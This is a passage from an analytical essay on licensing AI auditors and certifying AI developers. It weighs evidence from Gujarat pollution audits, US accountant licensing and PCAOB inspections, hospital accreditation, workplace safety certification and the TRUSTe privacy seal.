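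Low uptake shows that few people wanted the credential, but it doesn't show that the credential had no effect on safety. Miller's explanation, the exemptions and the general examination could each account for low demand, whether or not the software paper identified good engineers. There were also far too few candidates to reveal an effect. Suppose one engineer in 100 causes a serious accident each year and the licence halves that rate. If all 81 candidates had obtained licences, they would cause about 0.4 accidents a year instead of 0.8, and nobody could distinguish that difference from chance. The episode therefore doesn't show whether ACM was right about safety, although ACM's warning about exemptions fits what happened.

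Enrolment figures for an AI auditor licence could mislead in the opposite direction. If the law required the licence, every auditor would apply, and full enrolment would be no better evidence about safety than the low turnout for the software engineering exam was.

### Applying the test to AI auditors

AI auditing has some of the written material that an examination needs. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against it, including the competence of their auditors. An examination on management systems could draw on both. But neither provides an agreed method for finding dangerous behaviour in a model, so an auditor could know both thoroughly and still miss the medicine chatbot's dangerous doses.

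ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. Candidates take a multiple-choice examination on AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques. The credential can show employers that a financial or technology auditor has learned the concepts and vocabulary of AI, but a written test does not demonstrate that the auditor can find a fault in a working system.

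So AI auditing meets the body-of-knowledge criterion for inspecting a company's procedures, but not yet for testing its models. A government could license people to inspect procedures sooner, provided that the licence did not imply they were competent to test models.

Following the capabilities approach, examiners could avoid part of this problem by testing candidates on systems with planted faults. Because the examiners would know where the faults were, the marking would be largely objective, which might satisfy the legal concern that led engineering boards towards multiple choice. They would have to replace the systems often to keep up with new models and to stop candidates from passing on the answers. They would also have to check whether high scorers found more faults in real audits.

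In other respects, the case for licensing AI auditors is stronger than the case for licensing software engineers. Most software engineers work for the company whose product they build, which is why the Texas exemption covered so many of them. AI auditors by definition come from outside the developer, so a similar exemption would leave most of them covered by the licensing scheme. The exemption could still let a developer replace outside audits with tests by its own staff, unless another law required outside audits. ACM's objections apply more directly to proposals to license the people who build AI. Schneier's *Licensing AI Engineers* quotes a law-journal article that proposes requiring AI engineers to be licensed before they build commercial products.

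The comparison between software engineers and AI auditors is weakest on independence. A programmer's employer usually wants the software to work, so much of what it needs is skill. An AI developer may prefer a lenient auditor, so an auditor's willingness to report a fault can matter as much as her ability to find it. An examination cannot measure that willingness, but a licensing board could influence it through rules of conduct, which ACM's test leaves out. The rules would have to be stricter than those Texas adopted for its engineers in the 1990s, which allowed an engineer to accept a conflict of interest as long as he fully disclosed it. An AI auditor whose client chooses and pays her could comply with that rule in every audit by disclosing that arrangement.

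## Auditors whose effect has been measured: pollution auditors in Gujarat and American accountants

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has warned of the same conflict of interest among AI evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Measuring how far such a conflict distorts audits requires a second, independent reading of whatever the auditor examined. Economists obtained such readings for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment that traced the effects of the auditors' pay through to the factories' waste water. Research on American accountants examines longer education before licensing and inspections afterwards as other ways to improve auditors.

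### How Gujarat's auditors worked before the experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat created India's first system of outside environmental audits because government inspections seemed to be failing to control pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that each highly polluting plant had to hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could fine or close plants that broke pollution limits.

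The auditors held an official certificate, which worked as a licence because only certified firms could do these audits. Each team of four needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members needed a year's experience in environmental management. The regulator recertified teams every two years. Other safeguards limited each team to 15 audits a year and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

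In practice, plants could shop for a favourable report. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees, whereas a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up, and lost.

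### What the researchers changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They drew lots among plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, then removed from both groups the plants that turned out not to need an audit. This left 473 plants. The old system continued at 240 of them, the control group. At the other 233, audits for 2009 and 2010 changed in four ways:

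- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool and nothing from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

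The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment does not show whether plants would have accepted a levy to pay for it.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the re-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the re-check readings, a measure of how widely they varied. Dividing by the standard deviation puts different pollutants on one scale. For example, the legal limit for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, was 30 milligrams per litre. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment, re-checks found an average of 191 and a standard deviation of 203. An auditor who reported 28 for an average plant of this kind would score (28 − 191) / 203, or about −0.8. A score of zero would mean that the auditor's reading matched the re-check exactly. The researchers averaged the scores for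 water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the control plants. The auditors there had no warning, and the researchers did not pass the results to the regulator. These checks let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at plants in both groups.

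### Fewer false reports and less pollution

The old system produced fiction on a large scale. For airborne particles, auditors at control plants reported that 93 per cent were within the legal limit, but re-checks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors also reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit:

| Share of particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
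|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

The same cluster did not appear in the re-checks, as it would have if plants had been saving money by cleaning up only as much as the law demands. The re-checks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors' reports did, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to measure and document an excellent result.

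Across all pollutants, auditors at control plants reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than re-checks found it. The new system cut these false reports of compliance by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. It also cut average under-reporting of pollution levels by nearly 70 per cent. Some false reporting remained under the new system. Auditors put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

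The most informative comparison for licensing is between the same firm's reports under the two systems. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. Neither better auditors joining the scheme nor better credentials can explain this difference, because the same firm, with the same certificate, audited both kinds of plant. The evidence is a little weaker when the researchers measure each firm's errors directly against the re-checks. That estimate is in the same direction, but it is based on fewer readings and could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.12).

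Plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below control plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them stayed above the limits.

The regulator's habits probably explain why. In the year before the study, it had disconnected about one in ten plants from water or electricity, but it kept such penalties mainly for extreme cases. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70 per cent of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent of cases. A moderately dirty plant was therefore unlikely to face a severe penalty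 after an honest audit, and had little reason to change.

The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few control plants had very high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the high readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also far above average. They put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

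Even so, this is outcome evidence for an auditing reform, and it covers almost every step from audit to harm. The researchers observed the auditors' reports, the plants' response and the pollution itself, but did not measure anyone's health.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The experiment introduced the four changes together, and its 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. Re-checks do little if an auditor still wins business through a reputation for leniency. Assigning auditors at random doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. One of the four changes may have produced most of the effect, and a government that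 adopted only some of them could not count on the same result.

There is suggestive evidence about two parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under the system fell gradually from season to season, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses made auditors more truthful. But the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses began. Auditors also learned their first-year accuracy scores around the same time, which may have contributed to the rise, and the researchers reassigned auditors that year.

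Re-checks may also help even when the client chooses and pays the auditor. Control plants still did both when the colleges began visiting them, yet auditors who had recently had a client re-checked started reporting more accurately at control plants. The researchers treat this finding as tentative.

The experiment also cannot show whether the certificates helped, because auditors in both groups had them. Certificates backed by written safeguards did not guarantee honest reports, which is evidence against relying on a credential alone. They may still have helped once re-checks made false reports likely to be caught, because auditors then had a certificate to lose.

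Some of this applies less well to AI auditors. The main problem in Gujarat was honesty, since the auditors knew how to measure pollution and a second team could find the right answer a few days later. An honest AI auditor can still miss the medicine chatbot's dangerous doses, and nobody could pay her for accuracy without knowing which faults the chatbot has. Duflo and colleagues also point out that auditors in complex fields need time to learn a client's business, so assignments longer than a year might suit financial audits better. AI auditors would also need time to learn a developer's systems. The trial lasted only two years, which gave the colleges little time to start colluding with the auditors they checked.

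Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluation in that they are judgments about future risk that nobody can verify within two weeks. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of this arrangement. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency, one that rated new securities backed by pools of debt and one that monitored those securities afterwards. The monitoring team, which was less involved with winning business, was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

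Neither study was an experiment. An agency may know more about its largest clients, which could also make its ratings differ from a rival's. But the results fit those from Gujarat, and they suggest that commercial pressure can affect expert judgments as well as simple measurements. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which rating agencies would be paid upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee after an unwelcome rating, but the issuer can still choose a different agency next time. A developer that paid an AI evaluator in advance could also switch evaluators after an unwelcome result.

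### A fifth year of university for accountants

The Korea Times opinion column *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) calls for an AI assurance profession and points to the one that American securities laws built in the 1930s to audit company accounts. That profession later raised its entry requirements, and states adopted the change gradually, which allowed researchers to study its effects.

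In the United States only a certified public accountant (CPA) may audit a public company's accounts, so the certificate is a licence. Candidates must pass a national examination and meet requirements for education, experience and ethics. The education requirement used to be 120 semester hours, normally four years of study. In the 1980s several prominent companies failed soon after receiving clean audit opinions, and the profession faced the threat of new federal regulation. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants responded with reforms that included raising the requirement to 150 hours, or about five years. The institute said this would "improve the overall quality of work performed by CPAs". Florida adopted the 150-hour rule in 1983, and every other American jurisdiction had followed by 2016.

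The rule specified little about what candidates should learn. Most states did not increase the hours they required in accounting or business, so a candidate could spend the extra year on a second major or on courses that led to no degree. In Oklahoma, a bill that required graduate courses failed after four-year universities lobbied against it, and the rule passed only after legislators loosened the wording.

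Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, measured the rule's effect on supply. He counted first-time examination candidates at each university from 1984 to 2004 and compared universities in states that had adopted the rule with those in states that had not yet adopted it. The rule reduced the number of candidates by about 15 per cent. The number rose by 21 per cent in the year before the rule took effect, as people hurried to take the examination, but the later fall lasted for up to three years, so early examinations don't fully explain it.

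The extra year of study apparently deterred strong candidates about as much as weak ones. Barrios compared candidates who passed all four parts of the examination at one sitting with those who failed all four. The first group shrank by 10 per cent and the second by 14 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Strong candidates may have given up more by studying for another year, since they could earn more in a different career. Most of the weak candidates would have failed anyway, so their absence did little to improve the profession.

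Looking only at the pass rate would have led to a different conclusion. On average, 17 per cent of a university's candidates passed every part under the rule, compared with 16 per cent without it. But the average number who passed every part was lower under the rule, at 2.87 per university compared with 3.75. The rate rose only because the number of failing candidates fell by a larger proportion. If AI auditors faced a new entry requirement, a higher pass rate would be similarly poor evidence that it had produced better auditors.

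Barrios tested whether accountants who qualified under the rule were better at their jobs, using LinkedIn career histories for about 17,600 CPAs in 11 states. He matched accountants subject to the rule with others of the same gender who started work in the same year but were not subject to it. The two groups took about the same time to win promotion or become partners, stayed with their employers for about as long, and left public accounting at similar rates. The estimates are consistent with accountants subject to the rule reaching the second level of seniority at most about 95 days sooner. The rule's supporters had also promised better communication skills, so Barrios compared the job descriptions in people's profiles. Accountants subject to the rule wrote slightly shorter descriptions that were equally complex.

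An earlier draft of *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* reported that accountants subject to the rule left public accounting faster than others, but the later version found no difference. Neither version found an effect on promotion.

These measures have a serious weakness, because accounting firms may promote people partly for keeping clients happy. If the extra year had made accountants more willing to challenge a client, their careers might not have benefited. Barrios offers some reassurance by showing that promotion and tenure are correlated with several measures of audit quality at the state level. But he acknowledges that people write their own online profiles and may leave things out, and that the rule could have had benefits his data did not capture. The data do reflect some differences in education, however, because CPAs with master's degrees were promoted faster than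 those without.

Barrios reports that in a small earlier study, Clikeman, Schwartz and Lathan surveyed 400 CPA candidates in 2001 and found that the rule had no effect on their professional commitment or ethical outlook. Survey answers are weak evidence of how someone will behave when a client objects to a finding, but this result also gives no support to the rule.

*Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, 2023) reports that the rule also reduced entry by 13 per cent more among minority candidates than among others. Data on parents' incomes and financial aid suggest that the expense of a fifth year was part of the reason. According to Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants*, at least half the states have been creating routes to the licence that let candidates substitute experience for some university credits. These changes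 don't prove that the extra year had no value, since a state might accept somewhat weaker training to get more accountants. If states make the change at different times, researchers will be able to run the comparison in reverse and see whether audits get worse.

This evidence is about a higher entry requirement. It shows little about the effect of the CPA licence as a whole, because everyone in the comparison had passed the national examination and nobody compared their work with that of unlicensed auditors. Legislators designing a licence for AI auditors can easily require a degree or a number of hours of coursework, but this evidence gives them little reason to expect better audits as a result, particularly if candidates can meet the requirement with courses unrelated to testing AI systems.

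### Inspecting accountants who already have a licence

In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of American public companies under a private, nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides who may audit these companies, inspects auditors' work, investigates misconduct and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had also urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not, and companies continued to hire and pay their own auditors. The board's inspections therefore provide a test of whether checking auditors' work improves audits when clients still hire and pay the auditors.

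The test is difficult to do inside the United States because the PCAOB must inspect every auditor of a company registered with the SEC, which leaves no obvious comparison group. If audits improved after 2002, the inspections might have been responsible, but so might the scandals, the new penalties or the rest of the act.

Many foreign companies sell shares in the United States and use auditors from their home countries. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect those auditors too, but some governments have refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that prohibited them. Both groups audited companies listed in the United States, so American listing rules alone cannot explain a difference between them.

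The auditors open to inspection did better on three measures. They issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. They reported more material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in how a company controls its own figures. Their clients showed fewer signs of earnings management, in which executives adjust the accounts to make profits look better or steadier. The two groups showed no observable difference before the inspections began, which makes a selection effect less likely. The advantage appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

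Countries that admit foreign inspectors may still differ in other ways from countries that exclude them. A government that admits inspectors might also tighten its courts or stock exchange rules at about the same time, which could itself improve audits. Lamoreaux therefore describes the relationship as an association.

Other researchers have reduced this doubt by studying companies that the PCAOB does not oversee. An accounting firm in Brazil, for example, may audit one client with shares in New York and many with shares only at home. The PCAOB inspects the firm because of the New York client, but if the firm improves its methods, its other clients may benefit too. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) examined such companies in 55 countries and found that a firm's first inspection improved its audits of clients not listed in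 the United States, beyond any improvement from the threat of inspection. Shroff, in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, used the same spillover to compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with similar control companies. American rules do not apply directly to these clients, so a change in those rules is unlikely to explain their better reports.

*Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* cites work by Aobdia and Shroff and by He and colleagues, who found that international inspections increased confidence in companies' financial reports. That confidence may reflect better audits, since investors lose money when accounts are false and so have a reason to judge audits carefully. But an inspection that changed little could also reassure them.

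The main objection is that the measures of audit quality can be misleading. A going-concern warning is useful only if it goes to a company that is likely to fail. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 companies are about to fail. Before inspections begin, auditors warn about 60 companies, of which 30 fail. Afterwards, anxious to avoid criticism from inspectors, they warn about 100, of which 31 fail. Measured by the number of warnings, quality has risen by two thirds, but the auditors have caught only one more failure and raised 39 more false alarms.

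The count of material weaknesses has a similar problem, because a frightened auditor may report minor flaws as serious ones. A fall in earnings management is harder to explain this way, since an auditor cannot produce it just by issuing more warnings. But researchers can only infer earnings management from patterns in the accounts, and unusual figures can also reflect an unusual year. All three measures moved in the same direction, which makes a real improvement more likely than any one of them would alone.

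None of these measures tracks fraud or investors' losses. On the four grades of evidence, the inspection studies show a change in the quality of real audits, while Gujarat also has evidence on outcomes. An AI regulator that inspected auditors could repeat the accountants' mistake by counting the faults the auditors reported. It would learn more from checking whether the reported faults were real and whether the auditors had missed others.

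### Which features have evidence behind them

Independent checking of auditors' work has the broadest support. It was part of the package that reduced pollution in Gujarat, and PCAOB inspections appear to have improved audits even though clients still paid the auditors. Gujarat's colleges repeated the auditors' measurements, whereas PCAOB inspectors mainly review how auditors did their work. An auditor can satisfy a reviewer with careful paperwork and still be wrong, so a government that wants the Gujarat result should probably repeat some of the auditors' tests.

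Only one experiment has measured the outcome of no longer letting clients choose and pay their auditors, and it combined that change with re-checks. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where the audited party did not directly hire the auditor. Pooled funding for AI evaluators therefore has a good argument and a promising trial to support it, but no long record. The same is true of accuracy bonuses, which also can't be paid until somebody knows the right answer. Gujarat's rule that an audit firm must give up a client after a few years did not stop auditors there from inventing readings.

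These two cases give the least support to entry credentials. False reporting was widespread among Gujarat's certified auditors, and a fifth year of university had no detectable effect on accountants' careers. Entry tests may still be useful, since the colleges that did the re-checks were also certified auditors, and competence may matter more in AI audits, where the methods are less settled. But a government that can't prioritize both has better evidence for repeating audits than for testing auditors.

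A licence could still strengthen these checks, because a regulator that finds a false report can then bar the auditor from further work. A government might achieve something similar without requiring an examination, by fining the auditor or refusing to accept its reports. None of these studies compares those penalties with the loss of a licence. Any of these penalties, including the loss of a licence, would also depend on two competent teams being able to re-check an audit and get the same result. AI auditing has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, so regulators can't yet count on that.

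## Whether certified organisations are safer: hospitals, workplaces and websites

A government could certify AI developers as well as, or instead of, licensing their auditors. The nearest evidence on whether this would work comes from hospitals, workplaces and commercial websites, where researchers have compared large numbers of certified and uncertified organisations.

A certificate can help customers find safer organisations, and it can make the organisations that get it safer. Patients choosing a hospital can benefit from a certificate even if it doesn't improve hospitals, provided that good hospitals are more likely to seek it. A government that wants to reduce harm mainly needs evidence that certification improves the organisations that get it.

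### Accredited hospitals

An American hospital must pass inspection by a state agency or a private accrediting organisation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. About three quarters of hospitals pay for private inspection. The resulting accreditation works like a certificate.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that chose state inspection. It used Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions in 2014, for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. It compared hospitals within the same region and adjusted for patients' health and for the hospitals' size, ownership and location.

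| | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The researchers decided beforehand to require a p-value below 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05, because one of their four comparisons of deaths and readmissions could easily look significant by chance. Only the difference in medical readmissions met that threshold. Patients rated accredited hospitals slightly lower. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, which has more than 80 per cent of the accreditation market, did no better overall than those accredited by its competitors.

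Lam and colleagues' conclusion that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality is a little too strong. The difference in medical deaths narrowly missed a strict significance threshold (p = 0.03), and four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients would matter a lot if accreditation caused them.

A bigger limitation is that inspectors visited both groups, so the study compares private with public inspection and cannot show what would happen without any inspection. PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, a summary on a federal patient-safety website, suggests that the results may be similar because the two kinds of inspection have converged.

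Porter reports in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* that the Joint Commission issued a formal rebuttal. Pellegrini (2019) objects in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* that 93 per cent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds. Adjusting for size can partly correct for this, because 1,216 of the accredited hospitals were also that small. But only four state-inspected hospitals had 400 beds or more, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about large hospitals.

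Other research is more favourable. Pellegrini cites a count in which 135 of 170 articles supported accreditation or certification and only four were negative. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 found benefits, five found no benefit and none found overall harm. These counts give a weak study as much weight as a strong one. Much of the favourable evidence on deaths also comes from comparing hospitals that followed an accreditor's standard closely with hospitals that followed it less closely. A well-run hospital may both follow the standard more closely and have fewer deaths, even if the standard itself does not prevent any.

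*Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* avoided that problem by following the same South Korean hospitals over time. It found that after the hospitals became accredited, fewer of their heart attack and stroke patients died within 30 days. However, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of accreditation from the effects of other improvements in treatment during the same years.

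### Certified workplaces

Many companies hold certificates for management standards, which require certain procedures but not particular results. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, is one of these, so research on older management standards is probably the best guide to how certification would affect AI developers.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examines jobs, pay, and health and safety at nearly 1,000 Californian companies. It compares companies that adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Certification may have helped them survive, but companies that expect to survive also have more reason to pay for it, and researchers cannot match companies on everything their managers know. Closures also make injuries harder to compare, because companies that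 close drop out of the later figures and may have been the more dangerous ones.

OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, gives a better test. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records with government data on injuries at individual American workplaces from 1995 to 2016. They found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. They then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared their changes over time. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent.

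Suppose that an ordinary workplace has 10 injuries a year, and that a workplace about to seek a certificate has 8. If certification cuts those 8 by 20 per cent, the certified workplace has 6.4. A simple comparison would show 3.6 fewer injuries at the certified workplace, but certification would have prevented only 1.6 of them, and the other 2 would be the selection effect. A customer looking for a safe supplier could reasonably rely on the whole difference, while a government deciding whether to promote the certificate should count only the 1.6.

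The estimate still assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without certification. A manager who decides to improve safety may apply for the certificate and replace the most dangerous machines in the same year, and the estimate would then attribute the effect of the new machines to the certificate. Companies also record their own injuries, and one that wants to look safe may record fewer.

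The sample was smaller than the span of years suggests. According to the podcast episode *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, ten certification bodies supplied the researchers with just over 1,300 certifications. The injury data came from a survey of a sample of workplaces, and BSI, which sells certification, says the analysis centred on roughly 300 certified workplaces. BSI also claims that the research conclusively proved the standard's benefits to organisations, but matched comparisons cannot provide conclusive proof.

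### Inspections assigned at random

Choosing at random which organisations to check can remove most of the doubt about selection. California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections this way, from a list of eligible workplaces. Without random selection, a comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces can easily mislead, because inspectors often go where they expect trouble. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), such comparisons can be highly inaccurate even after standard statistical adjustments.

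*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not picked. *OSHA Inspections* (Blanding, 2012) reports that injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the uninspected workplaces and injury costs by 26 per cent, with an average saving of $350,000 per company. Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers had found no reduction in employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. With 409 workplaces in each group, they could have missed small losses.

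The inspection study provides outcome evidence from something close to an experiment, so it deserves more confidence than the OHSAS estimate, although the reduction in injuries is only about half as large. The larger OHSAS figure doesn't show that certification works better, because the OHSAS companies volunteered and adopted a whole set of procedures, while the inspected companies had not asked to be visited. Some of the OHSAS figure may also reflect differences between companies that sought certification and those that didn't, which the matching failed to remove.

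In the Californian inspections, an outsider visited the workplace and the state could penalise violations the inspector found. Levine and colleagues cannot say how much the visit and the threat of penalties each contributed. A private certifier can normally only visit and threaten to withdraw its certificate.

### A privacy seal that untrustworthy sites were more likely to carry

The selection effect was favourable for OHSAS 18001 because safer workplaces applied. The opposite, which economists call adverse selection, occurs when an offer appeals most to the people it should least attract, as when bad drivers buy more car insurance than good ones.

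Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for adverse selection among about half a million popular websites, some of which displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed each site's downloads on a test computer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

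| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Sites without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Adverse selection can arise because a site's owner knows whether it will sell visitors' addresses and visitors do not. A famous shop has little need of a seal, but a site that intends to sell addresses can gain a lot if the seal persuades wary visitors to sign up. A certifier could prevent this by identifying such sites and refusing them, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. It also earned a fee of up to $7,999 a year for each site it accepted and nothing for a refusal. A dishonest site could therefore get the seal about as easily as an honest one and had more reason to want it.

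A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data on popular sites, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites. A site picked at random from the data had a 2.5 per cent chance of being untrustworthy, but if it carried the seal, the chance rose to 5.4 per cent.

If visitors had known this, the seal would have become worthless and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman argues that it kept its value because some visitors learn slowly. Respectable companies founded TRUSTe and gave the seal a good name, which later members could exploit until the public noticed. TRUSTe's old membership lists fit this account. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006. However, Edelman had to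 judge earlier members by their later behaviour, because nobody had tested the sites at the time.

TRUSTe also rarely acted against its members. It received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and Edelman's study, and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in ten years.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed his conclusion, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both statements are consistent with Edelman's figures. If enough bad sites apply, rejecting one in eight still leaves a group that is worse than average. The changes may even have improved each site, but Edelman measured whether the seal was a good guide for visitors, not its effect on the sites that earned it.

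Edelman also judged sites by a standard that TRUSTe had not set. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send or forbid it to distribute spyware, so a site could comply fully and still count as untrustworthy in his test. Edelman answers that users regard a seal as a general sign of good conduct. That is a reasonable defence, and users' trust in the seal is another example of the false reassurance that ACM feared from licensing software engineers.

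BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1 per cent) were untrustworthy. Edelman credits the stricter requirements, but the difference could be due to chance, since about seven of the sites would have been untrustworthy at the average rate. Among sites with forms or downloads, he estimated that those with the seal were less likely to be trustworthy, though that could also be due to chance. The programme also stayed small. It had a backlog of applications and later closed to new applicants.

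### Why the results differ

The schemes differed in how outsiders checked an organisation, what happened if it failed and who took part.

| Scheme | Check | If the organisation fails | Who takes part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital accreditation | Visits by a private accreditor | It may lose Medicare payments | Most hospitals, especially large urban ones | Similar to state inspection |
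| OHSAS 18001 | Review of safety procedures | It does not get the certificate | Workplaces that were already safer | Estimated 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Random inspections in California | Visit by a state inspector | The state can penalise it | Workplaces picked by lot | 9.4% lower injury rate |
| TRUSTe seal | Mostly self-assessment | Very few lose the seal | Untrustworthy sites more often than others | More than twice the share of untrustworthy sites |

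No study varied these features one at a time, so any explanation of the differences is partly guesswork. Strictness probably matters mainly because it affects who applies. A certificate attracts good organisations when it costs them less to earn than it costs bad ones. For example, companies that already have good safety procedures can meet OHSAS 18001 more cheaply than companies that have to build them. By contrast, TRUSTe's fee did not depend on how a site behaved, and its review was lenient, so dishonest sites could be certified at little extra cost.

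The California results also suggest that checks can reduce harm among organisations that did not volunteer for them. In the other three schemes, the organisation chose its inspector or decided whether to have one.

Patient mortality can also vary with the timing of an accreditation visit. The Joint Commission made its hospital visits unannounced in 2006 (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011, *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*). In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, Barnett and colleagues examined Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals in the three weeks before and after such visits. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, mortality fell among patients admitted during the week of the visit and then returned to its previous level.

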